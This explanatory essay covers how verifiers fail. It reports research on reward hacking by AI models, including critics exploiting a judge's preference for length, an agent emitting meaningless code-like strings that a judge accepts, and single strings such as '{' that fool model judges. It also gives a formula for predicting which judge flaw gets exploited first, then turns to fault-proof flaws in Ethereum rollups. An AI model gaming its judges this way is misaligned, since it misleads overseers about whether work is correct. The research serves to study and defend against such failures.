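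Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters, so that they could score as many answers as they needed, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised answers against a smaller model, its score kept rising, but the large model's score eventually fell. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) as showing that training on human feedback can encourage answers that are convincing but factually wrong.

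Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, observed the same pattern with a model judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times without seeing the reference answer, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. Even with eight votes averaged, the reward on new problems kept rising as training continued, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

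They then added a critic, played by the same model, which earned more reward when the solution received fewer votes. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an exact answer checker provided the reward. The gain at the peak is small, but holding accuracy near the peak matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall.

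The comparison may somewhat overstate the critic's effect. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower when training with a critic, and only about half of each batch taught the model to write solutions. The model therefore had less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge in the same number of steps.

Training can also make the critic dishonest. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Since the model could solve most of the problems after a little training, the critic must have been persuading the judge to reject many correct solutions, which raises c. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will probably exploit the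 judge by default unless developers restrict them.

### Strings that fool a model judge

Some exploits of model judges involve no persuasion. Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, tests AI agents on tasks in a simulated smartphone, such as sending messages and booking cabs. When an agent takes an action that changes something, the verifier compares it with a correct action written by a person. The verifier applies exact rules to items such as email identifiers and uses a language model to judge free text.

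In *GAIA2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) trained an agent against an early version of this verifier. On search tasks, where the agent only has to send the user an answer, it learned to fill the message with increasingly complex strings that looked like code. When asked to find the contact with whom the user had the most scheduled events, the agent replied with long, nested "if" statements that contained no meaningful information, and the judge accepted them. Froger and colleagues added a general check on the message's style, which stopped this exploit and prevented further ones in their follow-up experiments.

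They also compared the verifier with a language model that judged the whole task by itself, using 450 human-labelled attempts. Only 53% of the attempts this judge accepted were right, compared with 99% for the full verifier. Together with the other published figures, this implies that s was about 33% for the judge and below 1% for the full verifier. These are average rates, since the attempts came from various models that were simply trying to complete the tasks.

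A judge may accept meaningless text even when it is given the right answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied seven language models that compare a submitted answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. One judge accepted a lone opening brace, "{", on 63% of 471 problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. Its verdicts on ordinary answers were 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the model its developers had built it from. The older model accepted the two strings on only 13% and 37% of problems, so choosing the judge with the higher accuracy on ordinary answers would have meant choosing the one that was easier to fool.

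Lyu and colleagues wanted to predict which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first during training. Their measure, called exposure, is the expected number of rewarded uses of a string per training step. With 256 answers per step, it equals

256 × (share of answers that use the string) × (false-acceptance rate for the string).

If a model submits "{" in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 69% of the time, the exposure is about 3.5. If "Thought process:" makes up only 0.5% of answers and the judge accepts it 86% of the time, its exposure is about 1.1. The model should exploit "{" first, even though the judge is more likely to accept the other string.

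Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, the model first exploited the string with the highest exposure, but that string also had the highest false-acceptance rate in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an exploit may be the only accepted answer in its group, which gives it a much larger advantage in training.

This happened only after Lyu and colleagues made the strings more common. The original model produced strings of the kinds they studied in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and it did not learn to exploit any of them within 300 training steps. They therefore trained it first on a set of correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the strings. The experiment shows which flaw a model finds first once it sometimes tries several, but not how often ordinary training leads to such exploits. One of the seven judges accepted each string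 on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model exploited it.

Exposure predicts only which string a model exploits first. In a further experiment, Lyu and colleagues gave each model two strings. In three of the four runs where the more common string had the lower false-acceptance rate, the model exploited that string first but had switched to the other by step 300. Longer training can therefore lead a model to a string that the judge accepts more often, as long as the model still tries that string occasionally.

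Blocking individual strings gave little protection. In each of four runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one of the strings, and the model exploited a different one. The style check in Gaia2 may have worked better because it covers a whole class of messages.

Low exposure does not protect against an advisor that deliberately searches for a flaw. Such an advisor can submit the string that the judge accepts most often, no matter how rarely a model would write it by chance.

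## Fault proofs on Ethereum rollups, where one honest challenger is meant to suffice

An Ethereum rollup processes transactions away from the main chain, so its users first deposit their assets in a contract, a program on Ethereum that holds them until their owners withdraw them. Before it pays out, the contract checks what a user owns on the rollup using a state root, a short fingerprint of every balance and program there. Anyone who got the contract to accept a false state root could withdraw other people's money.

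The contract is therefore a decider, and it can't rerun all the transactions because rollups exist to avoid that work. Instead, an advisor called a proposer posts a state root with a deposit, or bond. An optimistic rollup accepts the state root unless somebody challenges it, usually within about a week. Anyone who runs the rollup's software can compute the right state root from the transaction data the rollup posts on Ethereum, so one honest challenger can expose a false root even if everybody else supports it. Arbitrum's *BoLD adoption for Orbit chains*, which describes the dispute system of one of the largest rollups, calls this the "single-honest party assumption".

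### How a dispute narrows to one instruction

OP Mainnet, the main rollup of the Optimism project, settles challenges by binary search over a computation. The two sides take turns making claims about intermediate states until they find the first block of transactions they disagree on, and then the first instruction within that block. The verifier is a contract on Ethereum that executes that instruction and decides who wins.

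Each side has a chess clock of three and a half days. Every move requires a bond, which grows by about 9.5% per level. According to L2BEAT's *OP Mainnet*, a proposal requires 0.08 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency), and a dispute that goes through all 73 levels requires about 691 ETH in total. The sides alternate, so the proposer's side posts about 330 ETH and the challenger's about 361. The winners get the losers' bonds.

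The bonds discourage false claims, but they also require honest challengers to put up money. If an attacker posts ten false state roots and defends each one to the last level, the honest side needs about 3,600 ETH at once, although it gets the money back when it wins. Researchers call this a resource exhaustion attack. Security then depends on whether the honest challengers can together fund every dispute in time, not just on whether one exists. Arbitrum tries to make this easier with a contract that lets people pool their money to defend the chain, according to its *BoLD FAQ*.

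### The return to a trusted proposer in 2024

Optimism opened proposals and challenges on OP Mainnet to everyone on 10 June 2024, according to The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* (2024). About two months later, the Optimism Foundation, which helps govern the network, switched to a fallback that accepts state roots from only one trusted proposer. The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024) reported the change on 17 August.

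The proposer belonged to OP Labs, which develops Optimism's software. Mofi explained on the company's behalf in *Upgrade Proposal #10* that audits by Spearbit, Cantina and Code4rena had found flaws in the dispute system. Nobody had exploited them, but the Foundation switched to the fallback as a precaution while OP Labs fixed them.

Code4rena's auditors found a flaw that let an attacker defeat a valid claim with a record that ran one block too far. Suppose an honest proposer posts the right state root for block 13. The binary search has room for far more blocks than the claim covers, so the honest side fills the remaining places by repeating the state after block 13. The attacker fills them with the true state after block 14. The two sides agree on block 13 and disagree on the next place, so the dispute moves there. The program should stop at block 13, but the contract gives it the number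 14. The program therefore continues to block 14 and computes the same state as the attacker, so the honest proposer loses the dispute.

Every instruction in this example runs correctly. The error is in what the contract has the machine check, like a test for factors that doesn't exclude 1. A right answer loses, so this is a false rejection, and an attacker could cause it on purpose. In Code4rena's *Optimism Superchain Findings & Analysis Report* (2024), an Optimism engineer confirmed the flaw. He had seen several earlier reports that identified the same number as the problem, but the honest side still won in all their examples. He added that for an attack to work, the attacker would also have to arrange who makes certain moves.

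Spearbit's audit found the other flaw, which could replace correct data with an error. Some cryptographic operations are too slow to run one instruction at a time, so Ethereum computes their results directly and stores them for the dispute. Users prepay for computation on Ethereum in units called gas. An attacker could request one of these operations with too little gas for it to finish but enough for the surrounding contract to continue. The contract would then overwrite the correct stored result with the failure, and the dispute could end with the wrong outcome.

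Another flaw allowed an attacker to win bonds from honest challengers. Some disputes need a large piece of data that a challenger has to publish a day in advance, but a challenger who had run short of time might get only three more hours. One auditor estimated the loss on a single late move at 54 ETH. The judge of the audit first rated the flaw medium because it did not let anyone prove a false state, then raised the rating to high because of the bonds. Such an attack can weaken the guarantee even if no false state root is accepted, since challengers who lose money despite being right may stop challenging.

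Code4rena's audit was a fairly demanding test of the verifier. In two weeks, 34 participants examined 1,847 lines of code for rewards and found five flaws that the report rates as high severity and eleven as medium. The report credits five participants or teams with finding one of the high-severity flaws, but only one person with finding the flaw involving block 14, so other serious flaws probably remain.

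The auditors also had an advantage over examiners of human or model judges, because a rollup's software defines the right state root exactly. An auditor can therefore construct one example that proves the verifier would err. When a judge believes a false argument about history or medicine, no program can show that the judge was wrong.

### What Granite fixed and what it left to trust

The Granite upgrade, scheduled for 11 September 2024, was meant to restore open proposals. It fixed twelve of the audit findings, and OP Labs rated two of these as high severity and three as medium on its own scale. The contract that stores the results of cryptographic operations now requires enough gas for them to finish. Granite also limited the size of the input to one of these operations, because some inputs that fit in a rollup transaction would have been too large to check on Ethereum.

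The fallback invalidated all pending withdrawals even though no attack had taken place, and users had to start the proof process again. In Mofi's example, a withdrawal begun six days before the upgrade would take 13 days in total.

OP Labs had put more effort into checking the fallback than the verifier. Auditors had examined the fallback before the June launch, but the company's rules did not require an outside audit of the contracts that decide disputes, because the fallback was supposed to keep users' assets safe if those contracts failed. For the same reason, OP Labs did not ask auditors to review the Granite repairs. Some forum participants objected that an upgrade meant to fix bugs should itself be audited.

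One of them made the broader criticism that a rollup of this kind can be safe with few honest members on its security council, the group that can overrule the proof system, only if bugs are unlikely. If bugs are common and the rollup is often in fallback, the critic argued, it mostly relies on more than 75% of the council being honest, which defeats the purpose of open proofs. On the announced schedule, OP Mainnet would have spent about 25 of its first 93 days with fault proofs in fallback. That is a single episode soon after launch, so it is weak evidence of how often the rollup would need a fallback later.

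During those days, the fallback relied on a single trusted proposer being honest and competent, or on the people with power over the system noticing its mistake and stepping in. This is a stronger assumption than with open challenges, where any one honest party in the world is enough.

### Later flaws

Optimism's *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* reports two more flaws, which Upgrade 17 fixed in late 2025. Both again involved the cryptographic operations whose results Ethereum computes directly. One of these operations ignores any input beyond a certain length, so an attacker could have padded the input on the rollup until it no longer fit in an Ethereum transaction. The honest side would then have been unable to load the result it needed in a dispute.

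The other flaw affected only test networks. It came from a planned change to Ethereum, a new limit on the gas that one transaction may use. Operations that had fit into one transaction would no longer fit, although nobody had changed the verifier. A decider may therefore need to re-audit its verifier whenever the systems around it change.

Optimism rated both flaws as medium severity, partly because an attacker would have had to play a dispute to the last level and put up about 300 ETH in bonds. If somebody noticed and voided the dispute, the attacker would lose that money. In the disclosure, Optimism describes its general approach as "assuming that bugs in the fault proof system do exist".

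More flaws followed in Kona, a newer program for recomputing the rollup's state in a dispute. Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* dates the audit findings to 27 January 2026 and says the fixes became public on 26 March, after the last operator had confirmed its upgrade. Spearbit (2026) rated two findings on Kona as critical, one of them titled "Attacker can trivially win a dispute game due to faulty trace extension mechanics". Trace extension, which fills the unused places after the last claimed block, also caused the flaw involving block 14 in 2024. Two separate programs thus had serious errors in the same part of the problem, as Knight and Leveson's missile programs did.

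OP Mainnet now uses a version of Kona as its main program for disputes. softstack, a firm that audits blockchain software, reports that releases in June 2026 included a required update to fix another soundness bug in Kona.

None of the Optimism disclosures reports a successful attack on the dispute system. This is encouraging for the system as a whole, but it is weak evidence that the verifier is reliable, because an attacker also had to risk a large bond, act in public and hope that nobody would void the dispute in the days before a payout. Without these safeguards, a verifier with the same flaws might have been exploited.

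The Block's *Ethereum Layer 2 Taiko halts block production following exploit* (2026) reports that somebody used forged proofs in June 2026 to take about $1.7 million from Taiko, another rollup. The security firm Blockaid suggested that the cause could be a flaw in how Taiko's bridge to Ethereum checks proofs. The theft did not involve OP Mainnet's dispute game, but it shows that attackers look for errors in rollup verifiers and can profit from them.

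### What each safeguard assumes

Optimism's first protection against a faulty verifier is a delay called the air gap. In the original design, a withdrawal can't rely on the result of a dispute until three and a half days after the dispute ends. This gives people time to correct a wrong result before money leaves, but it only helps if somebody acts during the delay.

Someone therefore has to monitor the air gap by computing the correct state root independently, with software that doesn't share the verifier's flaw, and comparing it with the result of each dispute. An episode at Base, a rollup run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, suggests that people may not watch closely. After an upgrade in May 2026, Base posted no state updates to Ethereum for more than 30 hours. According to MEXC's *Base's state update system went down and nobody noticed* (2026), a developer remarked that nobody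 had noticed because withdrawals took seven days anyway. This was a halt rather than a false result, which automatic monitors may be better at catching, but few users seem to have been checking for themselves.

If monitoring finds a wrong result, a person or group must have the power to void the dispute. In 2024 the Optimism Foundation held this power on OP Mainnet, and the security council could take it away. The power protects users only if its holder is honest and recognises the right result. A dishonest or mistaken holder can void a correct result just as easily, which delays withdrawals but does not by itself release money to a thief.

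This power also accounts for most of the financial deterrent. A bond of about 300 ETH is small next to the roughly $2 billion that MPost's *Optimism Partners With Succinct To Bring ZK Proving Across The Superchain* reported in OP Mainnet in February 2026. An attacker who knew of a working exploit and expected nobody to intervene would gladly pay the bond. It deters attackers because they expect somebody to void the dispute and take the bond.

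OP Labs also had to decide when to announce a flaw. Its 2024 proposal suggests announcing it immediately if it is expensive to exploit, and relying on the power to void disputes. If the flaw is cheap to exploit, the proposal suggests that the Foundation switch to the trusted proposer before anyone announces it. The policy depends on the people who discover a flaw telling the developers first.

The last resort is the security council, which can replace the contracts. On OP Mainnet, this requires signatures from ten of the council's 13 members and from the Optimism Foundation. Any four members can therefore block an upgrade by refusing to sign, whether it is malicious or an urgent repair. The high threshold makes it harder for an attacker to impose a false result through an upgrade, but it also means that a rollup with a broken verifier needs ten honest members to act in time.

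### Agreement between different proof systems

In *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, Vitalik Buterin proposes relying less on people by requiring two out of three different proof systems to agree. The first is the optimistic dispute game. The second is a zero-knowledge (ZK) proof, a short cryptographic proof that a computation is correct, which a contract can check quickly. The third is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that runs a program and signs the result.

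A state root becomes final at once if both the ZK proof and the TEE support it. If only one does, the state root becomes final after seven days, and only if the dispute game also clearly favours it. The security council may change the TEE's software immediately but must wait 30 days to change the other two systems.

Buterin derives this arrangement from a few constraints. Suppose three votes must be divided among ZK, TEE, the optimistic game and the council, and any two votes make a result final.

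- ZK and TEE need at least two votes together, because the optimistic game and the council are too slow for instant withdrawals.
- TEE and the council must have fewer than two votes together, because both require trust in particular parties.
- ZK must have fewer than two votes, because ZK systems still have too many bugs to decide alone.

ZK can therefore have at most one vote, so TEE must have at least one. TEE and the council can have only one between them, so TEE has exactly one and the council has none. ZK then also has one, and the optimistic game has the remaining vote.

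The design tolerates one faulty system out of three, just as a vote among three advisors tolerates one liar, but it requires most of the verifiers to be sound rather than most of the advisors to be honest. If each system had an independent 1% chance of supporting a given false result, the chance that at least two would support it would be about 0.03%. The gain disappears if one bug affects two of them, which is why Buterin wants the systems to be of different kinds. Two ZK systems may share code, and an attacker who finds a bug in one can keep it secret until a bug in the other turns up.

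Buterin accepts a second ZK system as part of the optimistic game, where challengers would use it to refute false claims. An attacker could then get a false result through only if one ZK system accepted a false proof and the other failed to prove something true. He considers that combination much less likely than both systems accepting false proofs.

Base introduced a related design on 26 May 2026. According to its documentation, Base abandoned the interactive dispute game because honest challengers have to contest every false claim, and if they cannot fund every dispute, "an incorrect state can finalize". In the new system, a proposer normally submits a signature from a TEE, and anybody can refute a false claim with a single ZK proof.

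Base's version requires less agreement than Buterin's. L2BEAT's *Base Chain* says that a claim with one proof becomes final after five days if no challenge succeeds, and a claim with both proofs after one day. A false claim with only a TEE signature can therefore become final unless an honest challenger refutes it within five days. If someone shows that a proof system has supported two contradictory results, a contract permanently disables that system. But Coinbase alone controls the list of TEEs that the contract accepts.

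This design has had flaws too. Immunefi, a platform that pays researchers for finding bugs, lists a report that challengers' ZK proofs divided the rollup's history into segments of ten blocks, while the contract on Ethereum expected segments of 30. According to the report's title, this prevented ZK proofs from correcting invalid proposals. An honest challenger with the right answer would therefore have had no way to get it accepted.

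ZK proofs also rely on mathematics that can turn out to be weaker than expected. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, Kadianakis (2025) writes for the Ethereum Foundation that many such systems depend on unproven conjectures, some of which researchers have recently disproved. A system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80, which would make a forgery about a million times easier. Kadianakis considers a soundness error worse than other security problems because anyone who can forge a proof can create tokens or take any funds. The Foundation aims for 128 bits of proven security by the end of 2026.

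### Where the main rollups stood in late 2026

L2BEAT rates rollups in three stages. A few parties fully control a Stage 0 rollup, though if it uses fraud proofs, at least five outsiders must be able to submit them. At Stage 1, apart from bugs, only an attacker who has compromised at least 75% of the security council can push through an invalid withdrawal or permanently block a valid one. At Stage 2, anyone can challenge, users have at least 30 days to leave before an unwanted upgrade, and the council may intervene immediately only when the contracts have detected an error.

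L2BEAT has since made Stage 1 stricter with a "walkaway test", which requires these protections to work even if the council stops acting. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* gives the example of Kinto, a former Stage 1 rollup whose eight council members were its only challengers. Any one of them could dispute a false state root, so Kinto needed one honest advisor out of eight, but outsiders could not help if all eight failed to act. A commenter on the proposal objected that independence from the council belongs in Stage 2.

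OP Mainnet, Base and Arbitrum One were all at Stage 1 in late 2026 and passed the new test. The figures below come from L2BEAT, including its *Arbitrum One* page.

| Rollup | Way of refuting a false result | Time allowed | Bond for a proposal | Council signatures needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum One | Interactive dispute over one instruction | 6 days 8 hours | 3,600 ETH | 9 of 12 |
| Base | One ZK proof | 5 days, or 1 day if both proofs agree | 0.05 ETH | 8 of 11, plus Coinbase |
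| OP Mainnet | Interactive dispute over one instruction | 3.5 days per side | 0.08 ETH | 10 of 13, plus the Optimism Foundation |

Arbitrum One secured just over $16 billion in the spring of 2026 and Base about $12 billion, according to The Defiant's *Base Pushes Toward Final L2 Stage with First Independent Upgrade*. Arbitrum One's bond is much larger, but L2BEAT still warns that an attacker could steal funds from the rollup through a resource exhaustion attack.

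All three rollups fall short of Stage 2 because their councils can change the contracts without notice. Arbitrum's council used this power in May 2026 to fix a flaw that could have blocked the rollup's governance, though no funds were at risk.

Giving up that power would remove a protection that Optimism has already used. Auditors found the 2024 flaws by reading code, before anybody exploited them and before the contracts recorded any contradiction. Under the Stage 2 rules, nobody could have responded to an audit report by immediately switching OP Mainnet to a trusted proposer. The developers would have had to give users 30 days' notice of a repair and hope that no attacker found the flaws in the meantime.
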